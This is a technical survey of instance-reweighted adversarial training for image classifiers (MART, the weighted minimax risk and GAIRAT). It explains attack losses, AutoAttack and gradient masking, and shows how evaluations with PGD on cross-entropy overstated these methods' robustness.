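# Instance-reweighted adversarial training and its failure under stronger attacks

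## Adversarial training, instance weights and the attacks used to test them

Instance-reweighted adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network on these images and weights them equally. The reweighted methods give some of them more weight, usually those close to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes. The best-known method, GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021. Its robustness figures were well above those of ordinary adversarial training, but they came from one kind of attack. Within months, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting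 in Adversarial Training* that GAIRAT did clearly worse than ordinary adversarial training under another kind of attack.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an image $x$ and computes logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one raw score per class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order. An adversarial example for an image $x$ with true class $y$ is another valid image within a small distance of $x$ that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$. The threat model defines what counts as a small distance and what the attacker knows.

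The usual distance is $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a budget under which any number of pixels may change, each by up to the limit. Most results on weighted training concern CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 is normally 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Some papers instead use 0.031, which is about one per cent smaller. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain that figure as 8/256. The attacker is normally "white-box", with full access to the network's architecture and weights. A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

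Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is only an upper limit on real robustness, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images. The figure therefore means little without the name of the attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas proving that it works would require showing that no attack can succeed.

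### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

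Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, keeps only the sign of each change, and moves every pixel by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The first step usually starts from a random point within the allowed range.

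On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven-step PGD with a step size of 2 and a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ of 8, both on the 0 to 255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The twenty-step version, PGD-20, became the standard test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) gives its usual settings as one random start and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. The paper also describes a stronger version, PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts and counts an image as misclassified if the network gets it wrong at any of those 200 steps.

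Nearly all the networks are residual networks, a design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers with weights. Names such as WRN-32-10 follow the notation of *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), and this one denotes a network with 32 convolutional layers and ten times the usual width.

PGD was widely trusted as a test of robustness because Mądry and colleagues had restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. This is good evidence, but it covers only the maxima of the cross-entropy loss, on networks given ordinary training or equally weighted adversarial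 training. It doesn't show whether increasing the cross-entropy is always the best way to produce a wrong answer, or whether the losses would still cluster under a different training method.

### Adding weights to the objective

Instance reweighting changes only the outer problem. For $n$ training images, with $\tilde{x}_i$ the attacked version of image $x_i$, the general objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \, L(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i = 1$$

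The attack on each training image is the same as before, but the weights change how strongly each attacked image influences the parameters. If every weight equals one, the formula reduces to standard adversarial training. The weights must average one because, as Wang and colleagues put it, the weighted risk has to stay consistent with the unweighted one. Without this constraint, a common factor on all the weights would act like a change in the learning rate, and a comparison with standard training would mix that effect with the effect of reweighting.

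The argument for unequal weights is that networks have limited capacity. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), the GAIRAT paper, notes that networks such as ResNet-18 can fit the whole clean CIFAR-10 training set, but can hardly reach zero error on the attacked images within 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Adversarial training has to make the prediction constant over a whole neighbourhood of each image, which is far harder than classifying the image alone. If the network cannot fit everything, it seems sensible to use its capacity where the boundary is still in doubt. Images deep inside their own class's region will be classified correctly even under attack, and they become more numerous as training proceeds. The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is a precedent because its boundary depends mainly on the training points nearest to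 it.

The GAIRAT paper argues that explicit weights are needed even though images near the boundary already have larger losses. It attributes this to a "blocking effect": a network that trains on loss-maximising images learns to prevent large losses, so the loss alone no longer separates the important images from the rest. A more serious difficulty is that the weights are meant to reflect an image's true distance to the boundary, which takes too much computation to find for a deep network. Every method therefore needs a stand-in for that distance. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify an image, and the method of Wang and colleagues uses the predicted probabilities.

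### Three losses for an attacker

PGD needs a loss to climb. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the same loss that trains the network:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The second loss comes from Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven objectives for finding adversarial examples. In their tests on handwritten digits, cross-entropy always needed larger perturbations than a simple difference of logits. With the target class picked at random, the average distortion was 4.35 against 3.47. Their explanation was that the gradient of cross-entropy is minute around the original image, about $2^{-20}$ on average, and rises to about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so that no fixed setting of the attack suits the whole path. In its untargeted form, the logit margin loss, or CW loss, is

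$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

The loss is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the right one. Carlini and Wagner's original attack also minimised the size of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the loss alone and called the result "CW", and papers on weighted training usually use the name in the same way.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, added the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

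$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the logit margin again, and the denominator expresses it relative to the spread of the top scores.

The three losses respond differently when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number $\alpha$. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class does too, and the network is exactly as robust as before. Take an image with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the true class first:

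| Factor $\alpha$ | Logits | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.002 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.5 |

The CW loss scales in proportion to $\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ cancels out of the DLR loss. Cross-entropy changes in a more complicated way, which its gradient makes clear:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

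This is a mixture of the directions towards each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. In the example, the nearer wrong class has about 1.1 times the weight of the other at $\alpha = 0.1$, 2.7 times at $\alpha = 1$ and 22,000 times at $\alpha = 10$. Rescaling therefore changes both the direction and the strength of a cross-entropy attack. At large scales the probabilities of all the wrong classes approach zero, and eventually the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, so PGD stops moving. Rescaling only multiplies the gradient of the CW loss by $\alpha$. Since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, its steps on the CW loss stay the same unless the scaling is extreme enough to cause rounding errors there too.

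The effect can be very large. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss but without adversarial training. Under PGD on cross-entropy, its robust accuracy was 90.2%. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a million, which does not change the network's decisions, and ran PGD again. Robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size.

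That is an extreme case. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with DLR. The CW and DLR averages are close, but on individual networks the CW loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### AutoAttack

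A researcher testing a new defence has to choose the attack's loss, step size and number of steps, and a poor choice can make the defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 paper as the DLR loss, removes these choices by using four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

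The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy. It adds momentum to PGD and adjusts the step size automatically, starting at $2\varepsilon$. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. This reduces the problem of a badly chosen step size, but the attack still has the weakness of the cross-entropy loss.

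The second component runs APGD on a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The targeted attack makes a separate run for each of nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting can make the attack much stronger. On an adversarially trained network from Zhang and Xu (2020), robust accuracy was 49.40% under the untargeted DLR attack and 37.54% under the targeted one.

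The third attack is FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack from the 2019 paper. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, rather than maximizing a loss within a fixed limit. At each step it approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface, projects the image onto that surface, and biases the result back towards the original. Croce and Hein proved that rescaling the logits does not change the attack's output.

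Square Attack, the last of the four, is a random search that uses the network's output scores but not its gradients (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019). It changes randomly placed square patches of the image by the full allowed amount, shrinking the squares over time, and keeps a change only if it reduces the margin of the true class. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Unreliable gradients don't affect it, but it is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10 networks whose gradients are reliable.

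The table shows how the parts complement each other on four networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation. The networks are by Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao's network.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
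|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result on Mądry's network, which is what one would hope to see. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% for their network, and a test with cross-entropy alone would have supported that figure. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square was the most effective attack, but the combined figure is lower than Square's alone because the attacks succeeded on different images.

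Across 49 deterministic networks (those with no random component), AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component, always less than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

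### Gradient masking

The failures of cross-entropy on some of these networks are examples of gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that the gradient may be too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction. Masking offers little protection, since an attacker can avoid using the gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker can train a substitute network, attack it and submit the resulting images to the real target. With small perturbations, up to 71.25% of such images fooled a defended network.

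Athalye and colleagues showed how common the problem was. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it. They also listed five signs that should make an evaluator suspicious:

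- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Zhang and Xu's network shows this sign, since Square left 66.88% and APGD on cross-entropy 71.40%.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fall short of complete success. With enough distortion, any classifier should fail.
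- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

Masking can also occur in models that were not designed as defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers for voting data and found that two of the architectures produced gradients of exactly zero. The networks were so confident that floating-point rounding often made their outputs exactly 1 and 0. On a third architecture, the strength of APGD did not rise steadily with the perturbation limit, which is similar to the last sign in the list. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

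The signs give reason to suspect masking, but their absence is weaker evidence that a defence is free of it. Athalye and colleagues warned that these behaviours might not characterise every case of masking. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence that showed none of the five as free of the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences that inject random noise into the network, and concluded that the list cannot serve as a conclusive test.

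## MART and the weighted minimax risk: weights before GAIRAT

MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) gave training images unequal influence before GAIRAT did. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. It concentrates on images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. In the same month as GAIRAT's paper, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (October 2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, proposed a weighted minimax risk, which weights each attacked image by the classifier's margin on it. Both methods did better than unweighted training against PGD on cross-entropy but lost much or all of that lead against attacks that used other loss functions.

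### Why MART singles out misclassified images

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the network classifies the clean image correctly. During training, however, the network always misclassifies some clean images, and ordinary adversarial training attacks them like any others. Wang, Zou and colleagues wanted to know whether these images affect training differently from the rest. They gave an eight-layer network standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, after which it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large set it got right, and retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently.

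Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during retraining sharply reduced robust accuracy under PGD-20, while leaving the correctly classified images unattacked hardly changed it. Attacking the misclassified images with a single-step attack instead of ten-step PGD had almost no effect. Adding a penalty for any difference between the clean and attacked predictions on those images helped most, and the same penalty on the correctly classified images helped less. The MART paper concludes that for misclassified images the choice of training loss matters more than the strength of the attack.

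### The MART loss

For a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$, which MART finds with PGD on cross-entropy, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(\tilde{x}) \;-\; \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\tilde{x})\right) \;+\; \lambda \left(1 - p_y(x)\right) \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training. The second is a margin term, which grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.5 under attack, the cross-entropy is 0.69. The margin term is then 0.51 if a single wrong class has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.11 if five wrong classes have a probability of 0.1 each. The paper calls the first two terms together "boosted cross-entropy".

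The third term contains the weight. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x) \log \left( p_k(x) / p_k(\tilde{x}) \right)$, measures how far the attacked prediction has moved from the clean one, and is zero if they agree. MART multiplies it by one minus the true-class probability on the clean image. An image with a true-class probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, and one with 0.3 gets 0.7. With $\lambda = 5$, the value in the paper's main experiments, the multipliers are 0.5 and 3.5. The reasoning is that if the network cannot classify a difficult image correctly without an attack, it may be unable to do so under one, but it can at least learn to keep its prediction stable.

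The factor smoothly approximates a yes-or-no test of whether the network misclassifies the clean image, because gradient-based training can't use a hard test. An image with a true-class probability of 0.3 gets a large factor even if the network classifies it correctly because no other class scores higher.

MART therefore only partly fits the general reweighting objective, because the two terms that push the attacked image towards its true class have the same weight for every image. The factors on the penalty also don't average to one, so the whole penalty weakens as the network grows more confident on its training images.

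Its closest relative is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES adds the KL penalty to the cross-entropy on the clean image:

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Every image has the same $\lambda$ here. TRADES also differs in its attack, which maximises the KL term rather than the cross-entropy.

### MART's results against PGD

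In the paper's main CIFAR-10 test, MART kept 55.57% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Its lead was slightly larger under the CW attack, at 54.87% against 48.29% and 45.98%. On a WRN-34-10 network, the best MART checkpoint reached 58.56% under PGD-20 and the best TRADES checkpoint 56.40%. Robust accuracy fell when the weighting factor or the KL penalty was removed, and when plain cross-entropy replaced the boosted version, which suggests that every part of the loss contributed. These removal and replacement experiments used only PGD-20, so they don't show whether each part adds real robustness or only resistance to that attack.

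Wang, Zou and colleagues checked MART for gradient masking. They reported that PGD-20 beat the single-step attack, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and that SPSA, an attack that works without the network's gradients, did no better than PGD. They took these results as confirmation that masking did not explain MART's robustness. Athalye and colleagues had listed the opposite results among the signs of masking, but the absence of those signs turned out to be weak evidence here.

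### The AutoAttack leaderboard

The highest figure in the MART paper came from a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, to which another network had assigned labels. It kept 65.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Carmon and colleagues had trained the same architecture on the same number of extra images with the TRADES loss, so without instance weights, and reported 62.5%. The leaderboard in the code repository *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists both networks:

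| Network (WRN-28-10, extra data) | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 87.50 | 65.04 | 56.29 | 8.75 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |

MART's lead of 2.5 points became a deficit of 3.2. This was an early warning about MART, but it does not isolate the effect of weighting, because the two methods also differ in the margin term, in the attack that generates the training examples, and in whether the main loss applies to attacked or clean images. Part of MART's drop may also come from a change of network. Croce and Hein caution that a reported figure may belong to a different model trained with the same defence, and the MART paper gives a clean accuracy of 86.30% for its network, not 87.50%.

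A better controlled comparison came from Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each of the three methods under one set-up and tested it with a combination of APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the DLR loss and a targeted attack on a margin loss. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images:

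| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

MART matched TRADES without the extra images but did slightly worse than standard adversarial training with them. Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to create "moderate forms of gradient masking" against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In an extreme case, a much larger MART network, a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data, had 71.08% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.63% under the stronger combination of attacks. Both figures come from the same network, so the doubt about the leaderboard entry does not apply here.

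They did not establish which part of MART's loss was responsible. In a separate experiment, they found noticeable masking when the training attack maximized a margin loss, but MART's training attack maximizes cross-entropy, and its margin term is in the outer loss. The cause could be the margin term, the weighted penalty, or the two together.

### MART and TRADES on ResNet-18

Later papers compared the methods on the smaller ResNet-18. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who proposed the weighting method MAIL, averaged five runs of each in 2021 and used PGD with 100 steps. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) used PGD-20. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

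| Comparison | Training | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Standard AT | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| 2021 | TRADES | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| 2021 | MART | 53.50 | 51.59 | 48.40 |
| 2024 | Standard AT | 52.72 | 51.80 | 47.95 |
| 2024 | TRADES | 52.82 | 51.82 | 48.96 |
| 2024 | MART | 55.15 | 49.35 | 47.63 |

MART led under PGD in both comparisons. Under AutoAttack it was 0.3 points ahead of TRADES in 2021 and 1.3 points behind in 2024. Its large lead under CW in the original paper did not reappear in either comparison, and in 2024 MART was about 2.5 points behind both unweighted methods.

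The reversal is more consistent on wider networks. On a WRN-32-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues found MART 0.7 points ahead of TRADES under PGD but 2.0 points behind under AutoAttack (51.40% against 53.40%). On a WRN-34-10, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 56.45% for MART and 54.81% for TRADES under 100-step PGD, but 51.21% and 53.09% under AutoAttack. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reproduced both methods on the same architecture and also found TRADES ahead under AutoAttack, by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

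There are exceptions. In the 2024 comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with many more classes, MART beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 19.18% to 16.82%. MART also remained 2.9 points ahead of standard adversarial training in the WRN-32-10 test. It is therefore a reasonable defence, though PGD tests overstated its advantage, and the literature still treats it as such. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) includes it among four baselines, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it as one of three representative training methods.

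*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES runs with identical settings but different random seeds could also differ greatly, and that in some of them accuracy under ten-step PGD was far higher than under AutoAttack. Square Attack accounted for most of the gap, which suggests gradient masking. The problem was more common with a smaller penalty, smaller batches, a higher learning rate or more classes. A one-point difference between single runs of MART and TRADES is therefore weak evidence that either method is more robust.

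### The weighted minimax risk

Zeng and colleagues started from a different objection to equal weights. The average loss over all images assumes that an attacker picks targets at random, whereas a real attacker with access to the network could choose the images that are easiest to push over the boundary. They call this a non-uniform attack. Their measure of vulnerability is the margin in probability on the attacked image:

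$$m(\tilde{x}, y) = p_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\tilde{x})$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the attack has succeeded. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} e^{-\alpha \, m(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)} \, L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, an image with a margin of −0.5 gets a weight of 2.72 and one with a margin of 0.5 gets 0.37, a ratio of 7.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the ratio is 1.1, and with $\alpha = 0$ the weights are equal.

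The justification comes from importance sampling. If $s$ is the ratio of the attacker's distribution over images to the training distribution, then the average of $s \cdot L$ over the training data equals the average of $L$ over the images the attacker chooses. Nobody knows the attacker's distribution, so the exponential is an assumption about it.

The weights have no trainable parameters of their own, although the paper's title calls the risk "learnable". The experimenter sets $\alpha$ by hand, and the weights change during training only because the network's probabilities change. The algorithm recomputes the weights at each step of the attack and again for the parameter update. Using the weights in the attack is another difference from the general reweighting objective, in which the attack ignores them.

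### Results against non-uniform attacks

The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18, a perturbation limit of 0.031 and PGD-20. Besides ordinary robust accuracy, Zeng and colleagues report two new measures. For the first, they attack every test image with ordinary PGD but count each in proportion to its exponential weight. For the second, the attack also tries to increase the weighted loss. With $\alpha = 2$ in the test, adding weights to TRADES raised the first measure from 19.78% to 23.62% and the second from 17.14% to 19.79%. Ordinary robust accuracy rose from 53.38% to 54.10%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, weighting raised the first measure from 52.15% to 66.71%, while ordinary robust accuracy fell from 95.59% to 95.20%.

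The fall from 53.38% to 19.78% comes from giving failures more weight on the same attacked images, not from finding additional adversarial examples. The measure also depends on the network's confidence. Dividing all the logits by a large number would bring every margin close to zero and even out the weights. The score on those images would then rise to the ordinary robust accuracy without changing any predictions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence.

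An appendix to the paper contains a more informative test, in which PGD maximizes a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The table gives the results for TRADES trained with different values of $\alpha$. The weighted columns use the first of the new measures, with $\alpha = 1$ in the test.

| Training $\alpha$ | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss | Weighted, cross-entropy | Weighted, margin loss |
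|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 53.38 | 49.50 | 33.36 | 25.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.10 | 50.34 | 34.03 | 26.14 |
| 1.0 | 54.05 | 49.66 | 34.90 | 25.59 |
| 1.5 | 53.91 | 48.98 | 35.62 | 25.49 |
| 2.0 | 54.10 | 48.95 | 36.36 | 25.70 |

At $\alpha = 2$, weighting raises robust accuracy by 0.7 points under cross-entropy but lowers it by 0.6 under the margin loss. Even on the measure that Zeng and colleagues designed for non-uniform attacks, the gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.1. The gap in ordinary robust accuracy between the two losses widens from 3.9 points without weights to 5.2 with the strongest ones. The differences are small and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs, but the comparison is cleaner than any of those for MART because only the strength of the weighting changes from row to row. Running PGD on cross-entropy for 100 steps instead of 20 did not reveal the problem, since the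 weighted network still scored one point higher, at 52.44% against 51.44%.

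## GAIRAT: weighting images by the number of attack steps they survive

Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues presented *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) as a talk at ICLR in May 2021. Its central idea, like that of the weighted minimax risk, is to give more influence to images near the decision boundary. The largest ratio between two images' weights is about 22,000 in GAIRAT's main experiments, compared with at most 55 for the weighted minimax risk with $\alpha = 2$. Unlike the weighted minimax risk, GAIRAT measures closeness to the boundary by counting how many PGD steps an image survives.

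### Limited capacity and unequal images

The argument for GAIRAT starts from the observation that networks cannot fit all the attacked training images within a normal training run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that using networks with many more parameters lowered the error on these images only slightly. Raising the perturbation limit made the fit much worse, and at 16/255 a ResNet-18 hardly fitted even the clean training images.

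Their explanation is that the neighbourhood around each image, where the prediction has to stay constant, grows as $(1+\varepsilon)^d$, exponentially in the number of input values $d$, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The formula is loose, because the allowed images form a cube of volume $(2\varepsilon)^d$, which is tiny when $\varepsilon$ is small. The measured training errors are better evidence, although they come from runs of 100 epochs and so reflect limited training time as well as limited capacity.

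The next premise is that images differ in how much they help place the decision boundary. "Attackable" images lie close to it and "guarded" images lie far away. To illustrate this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class, counted the PGD steps needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on each one, and projected the network's ten logits onto two dimensions. Images that needed few steps mostly lay where two classes met, and cats overlapped more with dogs than with ships. However, the plots show distances between the network's outputs, not between the images themselves.

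Guarded images also become more common as training proceeds. In standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18, their number jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and kept rising. If all images have equal weight, most of those in each update are then ones the network already classifies correctly under attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that images farther from the decision boundary should get less weight.

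Cross-entropy already gives more weight, to some extent, to images whose true class has a low predicted probability. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has a magnitude of one minus that probability, so the gradient is seven times as large for an image with a probability of 0.3 as for one with 0.9. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues add explicit weights because of the blocking effect, in which the loss becomes a poorer guide to an image's importance as the network learns to prevent large losses.

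The paper argues for this effect without measuring it. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training with a weak attack leaves mainly small losses, while training with a strong attack leaves a considerable share of both small and large ones. Large losses therefore don't disappear at the usual perturbation limit. The blocking effect may still make the loss less informative, but it can't make all the losses alike.

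### The link to robust overfitting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also offered their argument as an explanation of robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave this name to a problem they found on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, while the network continues to improve on its training images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training. Standard adversarial training stopped at the peak matched the published result for TRADES, and no other remedy that Rice and colleagues tried on its own did significantly better than stopping there.

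Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the decline begins because guarded images outweigh the few attackable ones. To support this, they measured how sharply the loss changes around attacked test images and used this as a proxy for the curvature of the boundary. In standard adversarial training, the measure rose abruptly at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell. They inferred that the boundary was twisting around individual images, which fits their account but would fit almost any account of overfitting equally well.

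Later experiments have instead pointed to hard images as the cause of overfitting. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. A ResNet-18 trained on the 10,000 easiest images did not overfit, while training on the 10,000 hardest failed and led to severe overfitting. When the network trained on the full dataset, it fitted the easy images early, and robust test error rose later, when the losses on the hard images were falling fastest. Liu and colleagues note that GAIRAT's weights are the opposite of what their analysis recommends. When they gave hard images less weight in a fast form of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 46.15%, compared with 44.48% for the unweighted method they built on.

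*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on this side. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the CIFAR-10 training set raised accuracy on attacked test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy on attacked images to 49.71%. Lee and colleagues also found that a network could reach up to 100% accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it trained on them, but had zero accuracy on them if it did not. They take this to mean that the network memorises hard images and learns little from them that carries over to others.

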